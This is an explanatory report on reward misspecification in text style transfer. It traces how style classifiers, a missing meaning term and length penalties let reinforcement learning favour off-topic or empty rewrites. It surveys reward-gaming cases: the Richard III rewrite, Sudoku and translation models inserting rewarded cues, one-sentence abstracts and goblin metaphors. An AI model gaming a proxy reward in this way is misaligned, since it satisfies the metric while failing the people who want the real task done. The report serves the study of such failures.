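# Reward misspecification in text rewriting: style classifiers, lost meaning and the KL penalty

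## Training a model to rewrite text in another style

Text style transfer means rewriting a text in a different style while keeping its meaning. It can be used to make an email more formal, simplify a medical text for patients, remove abuse from a comment, or disguise who wrote a post. One way to train a language model to do this is to score its rewrites with a style classifier, a second model that estimates how strongly a text shows a given style, and reward higher scores. If the score measures only style, the model can learn to raise it by writing sentences that have little to do with the source.

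*Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization* (Liu and May, 2025) gives a clear example of a rewrite that matches the target style but loses the meaning. Several systems were given a song lyric, "I'm not sorry that it's over", to rewrite in the style of Shakespeare. ASTRAPOP, a system trained to directly maximise style strength, returned the two opening lines of *Richard III*, which start "Now is the winter of our discontent". The style is hard to fault because the lines are Shakespeare's own, but they keep at most a trace of "it's over", in the winter that has turned to summer, and nothing about the speaker not being sorry. STRAP, an older system with the same basic design but no reward training, returned "I am not sorry That he is gone." This is weaker Shakespeare and not quite faithful, since it replaces "it" with a man, but it is recognisably a version of the lyric. A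 single line from a case study can illustrate this kind of failure, but it isn't evidence of how often it happens.

### Style and meaning

In Liu and May's formal definition of the task, a system receives a source text x and a target style s and must produce a fluent rewrite of x in style s that has the same meaning. In the *Richard III* case, the conflict is between style and meaning.

How hard this is depends on what counts as style. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) defines style as the patterns of word choice and sentence structure that can vary while the content stays the same, so every correct output is a paraphrase of its input. Other researchers define style more loosely. *Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee and Dušek, 2024), an introductory overview of the field, includes changing "The food is tasteless" to "The food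 is delicious" among its standard examples. Krishna and colleagues call that attribute transfer and exclude it because it reverses what the sentence claims. From here on, this report uses the stricter definition, because without it there would be no clear sense in which a rewrite had lost its meaning. Some cases remain unclear even under this definition. Mukherjee and Dušek point out that an author's subject influences the author's vocabulary, so some words carry both style and content.

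A system can easily match the target style or preserve meaning if it ignores the other requirement. Krishna and colleagues imagine a Shakespeare system that answers every input with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" and would score high on style and fluency. A system that copies its input would score high on meaning and fluency. They then built a dummy system that copied some inputs and answered the rest with a random sentence in the target style. On a formality benchmark, the usual summary measure (average each score over the whole test set, then take the geometric mean) gave the dummy 58.9, while two leading systems of the day got 58.7 and 58.5. When Krishna and colleagues multiplied the scores for each sentence before averaging, the dummy fell to 7.3, against 20.0 and 18.6 for the real systems. Style transfer requires good style and preserved meaning in the same sentence, so a measure has to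 combine the scores for each output before averaging.

Style accuracy and content preservation conflict even in systems that don't exploit the classifier. Mukherjee and Dušek report that content scores tend to fall as style accuracy rises, which they attribute to the entanglement of style with content. That can be only part of the explanation, because Krishna and colleagues' style classifier accepted 93.3% of the human-written reference rewrites in the formality data. At least for formality, then, people can satisfy a classifier and keep the meaning, so much of the conflict must come from how the systems work.

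### The shortage of parallel text

The obvious way to train such a system is on pairs of sentences that have the same content in two styles, much as translation systems learn from sentences in two languages. Mukherjee and Dušek call the lack of suitable pairs the field's biggest challenge. Pairs are scarce because people seldom have a reason to write the same thing twice. Researchers could build the best-known Shakespeare corpus because SparkNotes, a study-guide website, publishes line-by-line modern versions of the plays, 16 of which they aligned with the originals.

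Few domains have parallel text. Liu and Koehn (2026), in *RT-SFT*, list modern and Shakespearean English, formal and informal writing, biblical prose, medical text for experts and for lay readers, and more recently toxic comments with cleaned-up versions. Unpaired text is easier to find. Krishna and colleagues collected 15 million sentences in 11 styles, including tweets, romantic poetry, James Joyce and transcripts of telephone conversations, with no aligned pairs. But even unpaired text is scarce for private individuals. Liu, Agarwal and May (2024), who introduced ASTRAPOP in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, worked on imitating Reddit users from as few as five examples each.

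### Stage one: remove the style, then learn to restore it

STRAP, which Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2020, gets around the shortage by generating the missing half of each pair. For example, a paraphrasing model rewrites a sentence by Shakespeare in plainer English, and the two versions make a training pair. Doing this for a whole corpus yields pseudo-parallel data, in which only the plain side is synthetic. A second model, called an inverse paraphraser, then learns to turn the plain versions back into Shakespeare's own words. Krishna and colleagues trained one inverse paraphraser for each style. To transfer a new text, the system paraphrases it into plain English and passes the result to the inverse paraphraser for the desired style. The tweet "yall kissing before marriage?" became "And you kiss'd before your nuptial?"

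The method works only if the first paraphrase removes enough style, since otherwise the second model learns mostly to copy. Krishna and colleagues therefore trained the paraphraser only on pairs that differed substantially in both wording and word order, which cut a corpus of about 50 million pairs to about 75,000. They tested the effect with a classifier that assigned each sentence one of eleven styles. It was right 88.9% of the time on the original sentences and 42.5% on the paraphrases.

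That is a large drop, but random guessing would be right about 9% of the time, and a new classifier trained on paraphrases reached 65.8%, so the "neutral" text still has a fainter style. The paraphrase step is still useful. When Krishna and colleagues gave the formality system raw input instead, its style accuracy fell from 67.7% to 27.5%.

Paraphrasing also loses some meaning before any reward is applied. On an automatic similarity score out of 100, the aggressive paraphraser got 72.5 across the eleven styles, while a milder one that left more style in place got 83.9. In one case, a sentence that began "The machine itself is made of little straws of carbon" became "the machine is made of straw", and the inverse paraphraser turned that into a tweet about a machine of straw. It received only the paraphrase, so it could not restore the carbon. In another, the paraphraser treated "importuned"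 as a form of "import", and the biblical version became a question about whether someone had ever tried to import a man.

Still, STRAP preserved meaning much more often than the two earlier systems. When it always picked the most probable next word, human judges rated 76% of its formality rewrites as paraphrases of the input, compared with 22.7% and 24% for the earlier systems. In the same comparison, a looser sampling setting with the same trained model raised the share of rewrites that passed the style classifier from 71.3% to 79.3%, but lowered the share of paraphrases to 56.7%. The tradeoff between meaning and style therefore exists without reward training, though a reward can push it much further.

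The first stage is still used, with better components. Liu and Koehn replace the paraphraser with machine translation. They translate each stylish sentence into Chinese and back, and separately into German and back, which gives two training pairs per sentence. They reason that translation systems keep the content and drift toward generic phrasing. They then fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the pooled pairs, with no further training on a reward. In four domains (expert medical text, Shakespeare, formal English and detoxified comments), this beat prompting a model with a few examples by considerable margins.

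### Stage two: train on a score

Training continues after the first stage because that stage only teaches a model to predict particular sentences word by word. Its objective doesn't measure whether a finished rewrite reads as Shakespeare or as a tweet, and rewrites often miss the target style. In the eleven-style test, 48.4% of STRAP's outputs passed the style classifier. Liu and May compare this to statistical machine translation, where the training objective tracked the quality metric poorly and engineers began adjusting their systems to the metric itself.

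ASTRAPOP does the equivalent for style. Liu and colleagues first train a model as in STRAP, with GPT-3.5-turbo writing the neutral paraphrases. In the second stage, they give the model a paraphrase of one author's text and ask for a rewrite in another author's style. A reward model scores the rewrite, and an optimisation algorithm (they try PPO, DPO and CPO) makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

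In stage one, each paraphrase came from a real sentence in the target style, so that sentence was the correct answer and held the model to the content of its input. In stage two, the target author changed. Nobody had written the same content in the new author's style, so Liu and colleagues dropped the original sentences from the training data. That left only the score to guide the model. It combined style measures with a penalty for large differences in length, but had no term for meaning.

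The later paper *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) uses the same two stages, fine-tuning followed by PPO, and also uses no parallel data, but its reward includes a measure of how closely the words of the output match the source in meaning.

### Policy, proxy reward and distance from the baseline

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Given the lyric, it assigns some probability to every possible English sentence, and training changes these probabilities. The reference model is the supervised model from stage one, which stays fixed as a baseline while the policy changes. In ASTRAPOP, it is the model that learned to turn neutral paraphrases back into styled text.

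Training maximises a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for what the designers want. Here, they want a Shakespearean sentence that still means "I'm not sorry that it's over". Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the real goal. It can occur because the reward omits part of the goal, as when it measures style but not meaning, or because it measures something incorrectly, as when a classifier gives a high style score to text that no reader would call Shakespearean.

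Misspecification is a property of the reward and exists before training starts. It may do little harm if the policy never produces the outputs on which the reward and the goal disagree. Reward gaming, also known as reward hacking, occurs when the policy does produce them, and the proxy reward rises while real quality stalls or falls. This requires no intent, because optimisation raises the probability of whatever scores well. Under a reward that checks only style, for example, one famous passage of Shakespeare can score well for every input. Goodhart's law, from economics, states the general point that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

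To say how far training has carried the policy from its starting point, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an input x, write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to output y, and π_ref(y | x) for the probability under the reference model. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's probability. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

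Suppose there are only two possible outputs for the lyric, a faithful rewrite and the opening of *Richard III*. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After reward training, the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

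## What a style classifier rewards and what it leaves out

Liu and colleagues built ASTRAPOP's reward to move a rewrite toward the target author's style and away from the source author's. They measured how well the rewrites preserved meaning only when they evaluated the finished model.

### Two style terms and two scorers

Let x be the source text, y the rewrite, s the source author and t the target author. A style scorer gives SIM(y, t), the similarity between the rewrite and the target author's style. Liu and colleagues build two terms from it, which they call TOWARD and AWAY:

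T = SIM(y, t)

A = 1 − SIM(y, s)

The two terms sum to 1 + SIM(y, t) − SIM(y, s), so the reward rises by the same amount whether the output y becomes 0.1 more similar to the target author or 0.1 less similar to the source author. Neither term compares y with the input x.

For individual Reddit users, the scorer is LUAR, a neural network that turns one or more texts by the same person into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers trained it to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart. ASTRAPOP separately embeds the rewrite and a set of texts by the author in question, then uses the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings as SIM. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

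The second task concerns groups of writers. For example, the policy must rewrite an English essay by a native speaker of Arabic as a native speaker of Chinese might have written it. LUAR's accuracy on the test essays was only 0.53, so Liu and colleagues trained a classifier that reached 0.71. They started from RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model for analysing text, and gave it eleven outputs, or heads, one for each native language. Each head gives a probability that the writer belongs to its group, which serves as SIM. Because the heads are separate, one essay can score high for both Arabic and Chinese, and a higher T does not guarantee a higher A. The best models for this task used T without A.

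Liu and colleagues write that they left meaning out of the reward "for efficiency and stability". The saving in computation was probably small, since the embedding model they later used to measure meaning has 109 million parameters and the policy has 6.7 billion. Stability is the better reason, because each extra term needs a weight, and a badly chosen weight lets one term dominate the others. STEER, an earlier system they used for comparison, scored meaning and fluency as well as style, but it needed three reward models instead of one.

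### Short outputs and the length penalty

The first failure appeared in preliminary experiments, where training on T and A alone sometimes produced models that gave only empty or very short outputs. One likely reason is that an empty text has none of the source author's habits, so it can score well on A while adding nothing to T. A very short text also gives LUAR little evidence of style. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, argue that an author's style shows only over a sufficient amount of writing. They tested LUAR on blocks of 16 Reddit comments, whereas ASTRAPOP's reward applies it to a single rewrite.

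Liu and colleagues responded by adding a length penalty from earlier work on machine translation:

LP = exp(1 − min(|x|, |y|) / max(|x|, |y|))

R = T + A − (LP^α − 1)

Here |x| and |y| are the lengths of the source and the rewrite, and α, set to 0.5, controls how steep the penalty is. When the lengths match, LP is 1 and the penalty is zero. For a source of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an output of 5, the ratio is 0.25 and LP is exp(0.75) ≈ 2.117. Its square root is about 1.455, so the reward falls by 0.455. It would fall by the same amount for an 80-token output. The tables in the paper's appendix print the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward a mismatch in length. The minus sign in the main text fits the penalty's purpose.

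The penalty discourages short outputs but doesn't rule them out, because it is at most exp(0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.649, the value for an empty output. In the native-language task, where the reward is T minus the penalty, a 5-token fragment with a style score of 0.95 would still get a reward of about 0.50, while a faithful rewrite of the right length with a style score of 0.40 would get 0.40.

A change in length is also only one symptom of lost meaning, so a text of the right length on another subject gets no penalty. The lyric "I'm not sorry that it's over" has six words, and the first line of *Richard III* has seven. If length is counted in words instead of tokens, the penalty for rewriting the lyric as that line is about 0.07. The two lines that ASTRAPOP returned have fifteen words and would get a penalty of about 0.35, which a high enough style score can outweigh.

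### Why style scores also reward content

A scorer of pure style would give the same score whatever the rewrite was about, so the reward would give the policy no incentive to keep or change the subject. Real scorers also respond to subject matter, because their training reinforces any cue that separates authors or groups, and subject matter often does. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier could guess from an essay about cricket that the writer's native language is Hindi or Telugu.

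Most earlier studies of native language identification used a corpus with an uneven spread of topics, so a system could seem to identify native languages when it was really identifying topics. To avoid this, Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues (2013) built *TOEFL11* with 1,100 essays for each of eleven native languages, drawn as evenly as they could from eight essay questions.

The design does not rule out spurious links with topic, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it does. The balance is only approximate, with 142 essays by Japanese speakers and 12 by Italian speakers on the sixth question. Students who answer the same question can also mention different cities, foods and customs.

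Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, tested how much such details matter. They asked large language models to identify the native language of the writers of 440 essays from the same corpus, all by French, German, Italian or Spanish speakers. In one condition they added a name and address that pointed to the wrong country, and in another a misleading national stereotype, such as a fondness for espresso at the bar. The prompt told the models to ignore such clues. For Llama-3.3-70B, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false identifications) fell from 96.5 to 24.6 with the added name and address, and to 31.0 with the stereotype.

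Blanking out names and places restored the score to 95.6 in the first condition but left it at 28.3 in the second. Doing the same to the unaltered essays made almost no difference, so the model had enough other evidence to identify the language, and the planted clue overrode it. These were general-purpose models working from a prompt, and ASTRAPOP's trained classifier may be harder to mislead. But a policy under training can also plant clues, by adding a sentence that isn't in the source. To guard against such clues, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) mask names, places and nationalities before they score essays in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*.

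*Style or Content?* (2026) comes closer to ASTRAPOP's classifier because it uses the same base model, RoBERTa-large. It trained the model to recognise which English translation of the Bible a passage came from, and varied how much content the translations shared in the training data. Wang reports the results in the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023; current version runs to September 2026). A classifier trained on data where content perfectly predicted the translation was right 94.9% of the time on test passages with the same pattern, but only 55.3% of the time on test passages where it did not, against 50% for guessing. A classifier trained where content could not help scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the two tests. So exact control of content works, at least for a corpus in which every version contains the same verses. The essay corpus has much looser control, and Reddit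 has none unless researchers impose it.

### What LUAR measures

Reddit users tend to return to the same subjects, which makes LUAR's training task partly a test of topic. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) raised this problem for style embeddings in general in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*. They addressed it by taking texts by different authors from the same conversation, so that topic would no longer separate them. According to Wang's survey, a model trained without this control scored 0.79 on their data at telling whether two texts had the same author, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.58 when the different-author pairs came from the same conversation.

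The most direct evidence on ASTRAPOP's reward comes from *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, June 2026), a benchmark for style embeddings that tested LUAR-MUD, the version of LUAR that Liu and colleagues used. One test measures whether a model can match style when content differs. In its simplest form, the model compares a reference text with two others, one in the same style on a different subject and one on the same subject in a different style. It passes if it places the text in the same style closer to the reference. LUAR-MUD scored 11.29 out of 100, where guessing between two texts would give 50. StyleDistance, an embedding model trained on examples that vary style while holding meaning fixed, scored 44.23.

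Rivera Soto and colleagues also tested how well the models detect whether two passages have the same author. LUAR-MUD scored 86.84 on an easy set, where topic helps, and 61.10 on a hard set, where it does not. Every style embedding scored lower on the hard set, so topic does not explain the whole drop. CISR, which Wegmann and colleagues trained with same-conversation pairs, fell less, from 79.39 to 65.56, and scored higher than LUAR-MUD on the hard set.

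Wang and colleagues had taken a more favourable view of LUAR in 2023, concluding that such embeddings are largely stylistic, with a small topical signal. They retrained it on text with the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs hidden, which removed nearly half of all tokens in the most severe version. The retrained models were usually only slightly worse at finding other texts by the same author, and sometimes better. This shows that a model of this design can learn style when content is scarce, which is compatible with the benchmark's finding that the version trained on ordinary text tends to favour content when the two conflict. Style and content conflict whenever a policy must write about the source author's subject in the target author's style.

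STYLL, an earlier system, prompts a language model with samples of the target author's writing. In the ASTRAPOP experiments, it scored better than ASTRAPOP on two of the three LUAR-based style measures. Liu and colleagues attribute this to STYLL copying irrelevant content from those samples into its rewrites.

LUAR-MUD is still used as a scorer. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared several embedding models by how well they separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs, and used the top performer, LUAR-MUD, to judge imitations. Where authors write about different topics, a model can score well on that test partly by recognizing topic. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) instead uses separate encoders for style and content, on the grounds that a single encoder typically conflates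 them.

A style score may always depend partly on content. Names are the easiest content to remove. In one comparison in Wang's survey, masking proper nouns raised a model's accuracy across topics from 70.41% to 80.30%, while masking common nouns hardly changed it. But in a corpus of Greek newspaper articles by two authors, topic affected four of ten frequent function words, the grammatical words that researchers usually treat as pure style.

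Recurring phrases are another difficult case. Wang describes an experiment in which 18 people summarised the same text twice, thirty days apart. Each person's two summaries shared at least one string of seven to nine characters that appeared in nobody else's. Such strings are evidence of authorship, so it is reasonable for a scorer to give them weight. But a policy can then raise its score by inserting an author's favourite phrase where the source has nothing like it.

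### Omission and error

ASTRAPOP's reward is misspecified in two ways that need different fixes. It leaves out meaning, and its style terms give credit for things other than style.

Even a perfect style classifier would not measure meaning, so it would still give the opening of *Richard III* full marks. Adding a meaning score would address this, but it would not correct every error in the style score. For example, writing ability differs between groups in the essay corpus. Of the 1,100 essays by Japanese speakers, 233 received a low mark and 188 a high one, while German speakers had 15 low marks and 673 high ones. A classifier can use this difference to tell the groups apart, so a policy that rewrites a German speaker's essay in a Japanese speaker's style might score higher by adding mistakes that don't change the meaning. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the designers want.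 Blanchard and colleagues considered balancing the marks but decided not to, because they regard proficiency as a valid part of how each group writes.

The two faults also make each other worse. If the scorer responds to topic, a rewrite can raise T by taking up the target author's usual subjects and raise A by dropping the source author's. Both changes lose meaning, and a meaning term would penalize that loss, offsetting the gain in style score. ASTRAPOP's reward has only a length penalty to offset the gain, and that penalty is zero for any text the same length as the source.

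## How training finds the errors in a learned reward

Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of ASTRAPOP's native-language classifier on student essays. During training, the classifier instead scored text by the policy, a language model that changed with every update. Accuracy on a fixed test set does not guarantee accurate scores for the text the policy comes to produce, because training steers the policy toward texts with high scores, whether or not those scores are correct.

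### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose one rewrite in a thousand is bad but gets a higher score from the classifier than any good one. Checking a few rewrites at random will almost certainly miss the error, but sampling a thousand and keeping the one with the highest score will select a bad rewrite about 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63. Reinforcement learning shifts probabilities gradually instead of picking a single rewrite, but it also favors rewrites with higher scores.

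Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs it ranks correctly on a benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, so the benchmark figure can mislead if those outputs differ from the ones in the benchmark.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data of the same kind would not solve this, even in unlimited amounts. The reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs from the supervised model. If no available reward model can match human judgement everywhere, whichever one is fitted will make errors somewhere. The one with the fewest errors on the supervised model's outputs is generally not the best fit for a policy whose outputs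 have changed during training.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model at intervals on the same comparisons, with more weight on outputs that have become more likely under the current policy. They tested it by training a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Summaries from ordinary PPO beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model and changing the KL penalty raised this to 73.6%. In a separate single-run comparison, about two thirds of the gain came from the KL change.

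Ackermann and colleagues' reward model was trained on text generated by the supervised model, so it is most reliable when policy training begins. A style classifier lacks this advantage. Both of ASTRAPOP's style scorers were trained on text written by people, so even the policy's first outputs differ from the text they learned from.

Still, drift does not always do damage. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a run in which a small language model learned to answer questions, with a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was right as the reward. Checking all 25,600 samples against an answer key showed that the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the judge did not overrate the answers on average. The run was short and used questions with definite answers, which is an easier setting than style.

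### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its average under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

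In other words, π′ is better than π under one reward function and worse under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable.

The earlier example with two possible outputs for the song lyric fits this definition. Suppose the style classifier scores the faithful rewrite 0.6 and the opening of *Richard III* 1.0, while their scores on the real goal are 1 and 0. The reference model produces them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so it averages 0.64 on style and 0.9 on the goal. The trained policy produces each with probability 0.5, so it averages 0.80 on style and 0.5 on the goal.

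Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a set of clean rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less to the owner, because the missing kitchen is worth no more than either room that counts. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two together are worth more to the owner.

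The omission is harmless only if the robot is predictable. Suppose one robot always cleans just the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The reward that counts two rooms, but not the kitchen, gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, although the second cleans 1.9 rooms on average. Once policies can act at random, even a mild omission makes a reward hackable. This applies to language models that sample their outputs, because sampling makes them random policies.

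Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises the point to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where the probabilities can shift slightly in every direction. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because average reward is a weighted sum, with weights set by the policy's behaviour, so it rises at a constant rate in a fixed direction. If the proxy and the goal rise in even slightly different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are already nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because that region still leaves room for such a change.

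This makes a style-only reward hackable, along with nearly every other reward, including one with an imperfect meaning score, so the theorem doesn't help to choose between a bad proxy and a good one. A reversal counts however small the loss, and the theorem doesn't show that training will ever reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

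The theorem also doesn't cover every set of policies. For a finite set, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition to that proof. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, but they form a thin slice of all possible policies. For infinite sets without an open region, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't. Whether training finds the errors in a reward therefore has to be tested by experiment.

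### Wrong labels

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, ran such experiments by training text generators on rewards with known faults. Three of the experiments used Sudoku grids written as sequences of numbers. The model receives the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid and must supply the rest. A program can check every answer, so the true quality is always known.

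To build the reward, they trained a classifier on a million grids, half labeled "valid" and half labeled "invalid". Among the grids labeled valid, they planted 500 invalid ones, 0.05% of the total. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but it rated all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7 as valid. The test score could hardly have exposed this error, because the 50,000 test grids would have included about 25 of the planted ones with the same wrong labels, so the classifier's mistakes on them counted as correct.

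Pang and colleagues then used the classifier's estimated probability that a grid was valid as the reward. A baseline model trained only to imitate grids labeled "valid" completed 74.7% of its test grids correctly. During reward training, the share of outputs ending in 7 settled at around 85% and the average reward rose above 0.8, but the share of valid grids stayed below 15%.

This design makes the fault unusually easy to exploit, because all the wrong labels share one conspicuous feature that appears nowhere else. The same number of scattered mistakes would probably have done much less harm. But style labels often come from unchecked metadata, which can produce errors that share a feature. A Reddit corpus, for example, takes its author labels from account names. If one user keeps pasting the same song lyric, it is labeled as that user's writing, and a scorer can learn to treat it as evidence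 of the user's style.

### Misleading cues in correct labels

A classifier can also learn a bad rule from labels that are all correct. In their next Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues used 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 invalid ones. A valid grid never repeats a number in its last row, while 99.9% of the invalid grids in the data did. The classifier could therefore do almost perfectly by checking only the last nine of the 81 numbers, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on the test set. Early in reward training, the policy produced 133,283 outputs with no repetition in the last row. Of these, 92.8% were wrong, and the wrong ones earned an average reward of 0.983.

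Pang and colleagues found the same effect in real translation data. Experts had marked up to five of the most serious errors in each Chinese-to-English translation. The researchers trained a scorer to predict whether each token lay outside any marked error, and used its predictions to reward a translation model. The experts had found no error in 98.3% of ellipses, presumably because ellipses are hard to get wrong. During training, the share of translations with an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. BLEU, a measure of how much wording a translation shares with a human one, was 23.1 before reward training and did not exceed 21.0 in any run with the reward.

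In another run, the model came to favour the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the expert data. About 95% of its occurrences there were free of error. After training, the model rewrote a sentence about 66 countries reporting Zika virus transmission to say that they had "been able to conduct the evidence". In its rewrite of a sentence about parents complaining on Facebook after a school sports day, the parents "conduct the campaign day". In a further run, the phrase "in accordance with" began to appear often. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning such words would only lead the model to exploit other cues, some of them harder to spot.

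This experiment comes closest of all theirs to the failure in style transfer, because the policy distorted the source's meaning to make room for rewarded words. BLEU measures shared wording, so a drop of about two points doesn't show how much meaning was lost, but the example sentences clearly misstate the source. They also show why a cue that works on a test set can fail as a reward. In the expert data, "conduct" usually indicated a correct translation, but it no longer did once the policy could earn a reward by inserting the word.

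Style classifiers rely heavily on such cues. "Thou" is good evidence that a line is by Shakespeare when the alternative is a modern paraphrase, and a policy can add it to any sentence. A topical cue such as cricket works the same way, except that adding it also changes the meaning of the text.

### Outputs unlike the training data

A classifier's data may also contain no examples of some outputs it has to judge. In the third Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's data ended in 1. Its accuracy on the test set was 96.5%. When Pang and colleagues tried it on invalid grids, it accepted 1 of 1,000 that ended in 1 and 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. Reward training again pushed the average reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the outputs were valid.

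Pang and colleagues saw something similar in AgreeSum, a task in which a model reads several news articles and writes a summary that is faithful to all of them. The reward came from a classifier that judged faithfulness with 79% accuracy. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After reward training, more than 90% of the model's summaries had two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a nearly empty summary can count as faithful, since it contains little that an article could contradict. Part of the problem may therefore be that the reward didn't also require the summary to be informative.

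The empty outputs in ASTRAPOP's preliminary runs are a closely similar case, because an unfamiliar input and a missing requirement also both favored the same result there.

A reward that omits a requirement can produce this result even without a faulty classifier. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that explain their reasoning and then decide whether a post breaks a rule. The reward depended only on whether the final decision matched the correct label, which a program can check without error. During training, the explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no substance.

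In their last example, Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model to maximise BLEURT, a metric trained to predict expert ratings. The average score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but they found that translations of long passages became more repetitive as the score went up, even in runs with a large KL penalty.

BLEURT's training data contained almost no repetitive text. Of its 247,157 translations, only 58 had more than 40% of their three-token sequences repeated. Among long translations from the training run, those above that level averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, and those with less than 20% repetition averaged 42.3. BLEURT scored the two groups about the same, and this lack of a penalty was enough for the repetition to grow.

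All of these models were small; the Sudoku generators had 43,000 parameters. For the Sudoku experiments, Pang and colleagues also generally chose the training settings that gave the highest reward, which favours gaming. Their stated aim was to show that reward gaming exists in text generation, and they leave open how easily it arises in practice. Later cases show that it also occurs in larger models and without anyone planting a fault.

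### Full marks for one sentence

In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write artificial scientific abstracts with eight requested features, such as the research area, the organism and the type of data. They first trained it on real abstracts with a method that protects private data, which reduced the share of requested features it got right from 66% to 53%. To reverse this drop, they continued training with PPO. Another language model extracted each abstract's features, and the reward was the fraction that matched the request.

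The match rate went up, but the texts soon stopped being abstracts. In Hu and colleagues' example, the request was for a cell-level neuroscience study of fruit flies with no specific disease. The model returned a single sentence about whether a change in spatial memory formation preserved the connections between neurons in larvae. Real abstracts in the dataset average around 300 tokens, yet this sentence earned the full eight points. MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones, fell sharply.

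The extraction model may have made no mistake here. The reward checked each feature separately, and a single dense sentence can satisfy them all. A requirement such as "no specific disease" is even easier to meet by writing less. The reward didn't include a check that the output was an abstract, because the original training had already taught the model to write them. ASTRAPOP likewise relied on the supervised stage to preserve the source's content.

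### The goblin metaphors

The best-known case of a style reward going wrong comes from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began to use more and more metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These metaphors became even more common with GPT-5.4.

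The cause involved an optional personality called "Nerdy", which users could select for a more playful style. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Some of this came from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. But OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words.

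A creature metaphor is a reasonable sign of a playful style, much as "conduct" was a reasonable sign of a correct translation. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness in general, but training made creature metaphors, one of the easiest markers of playfulness, more common.

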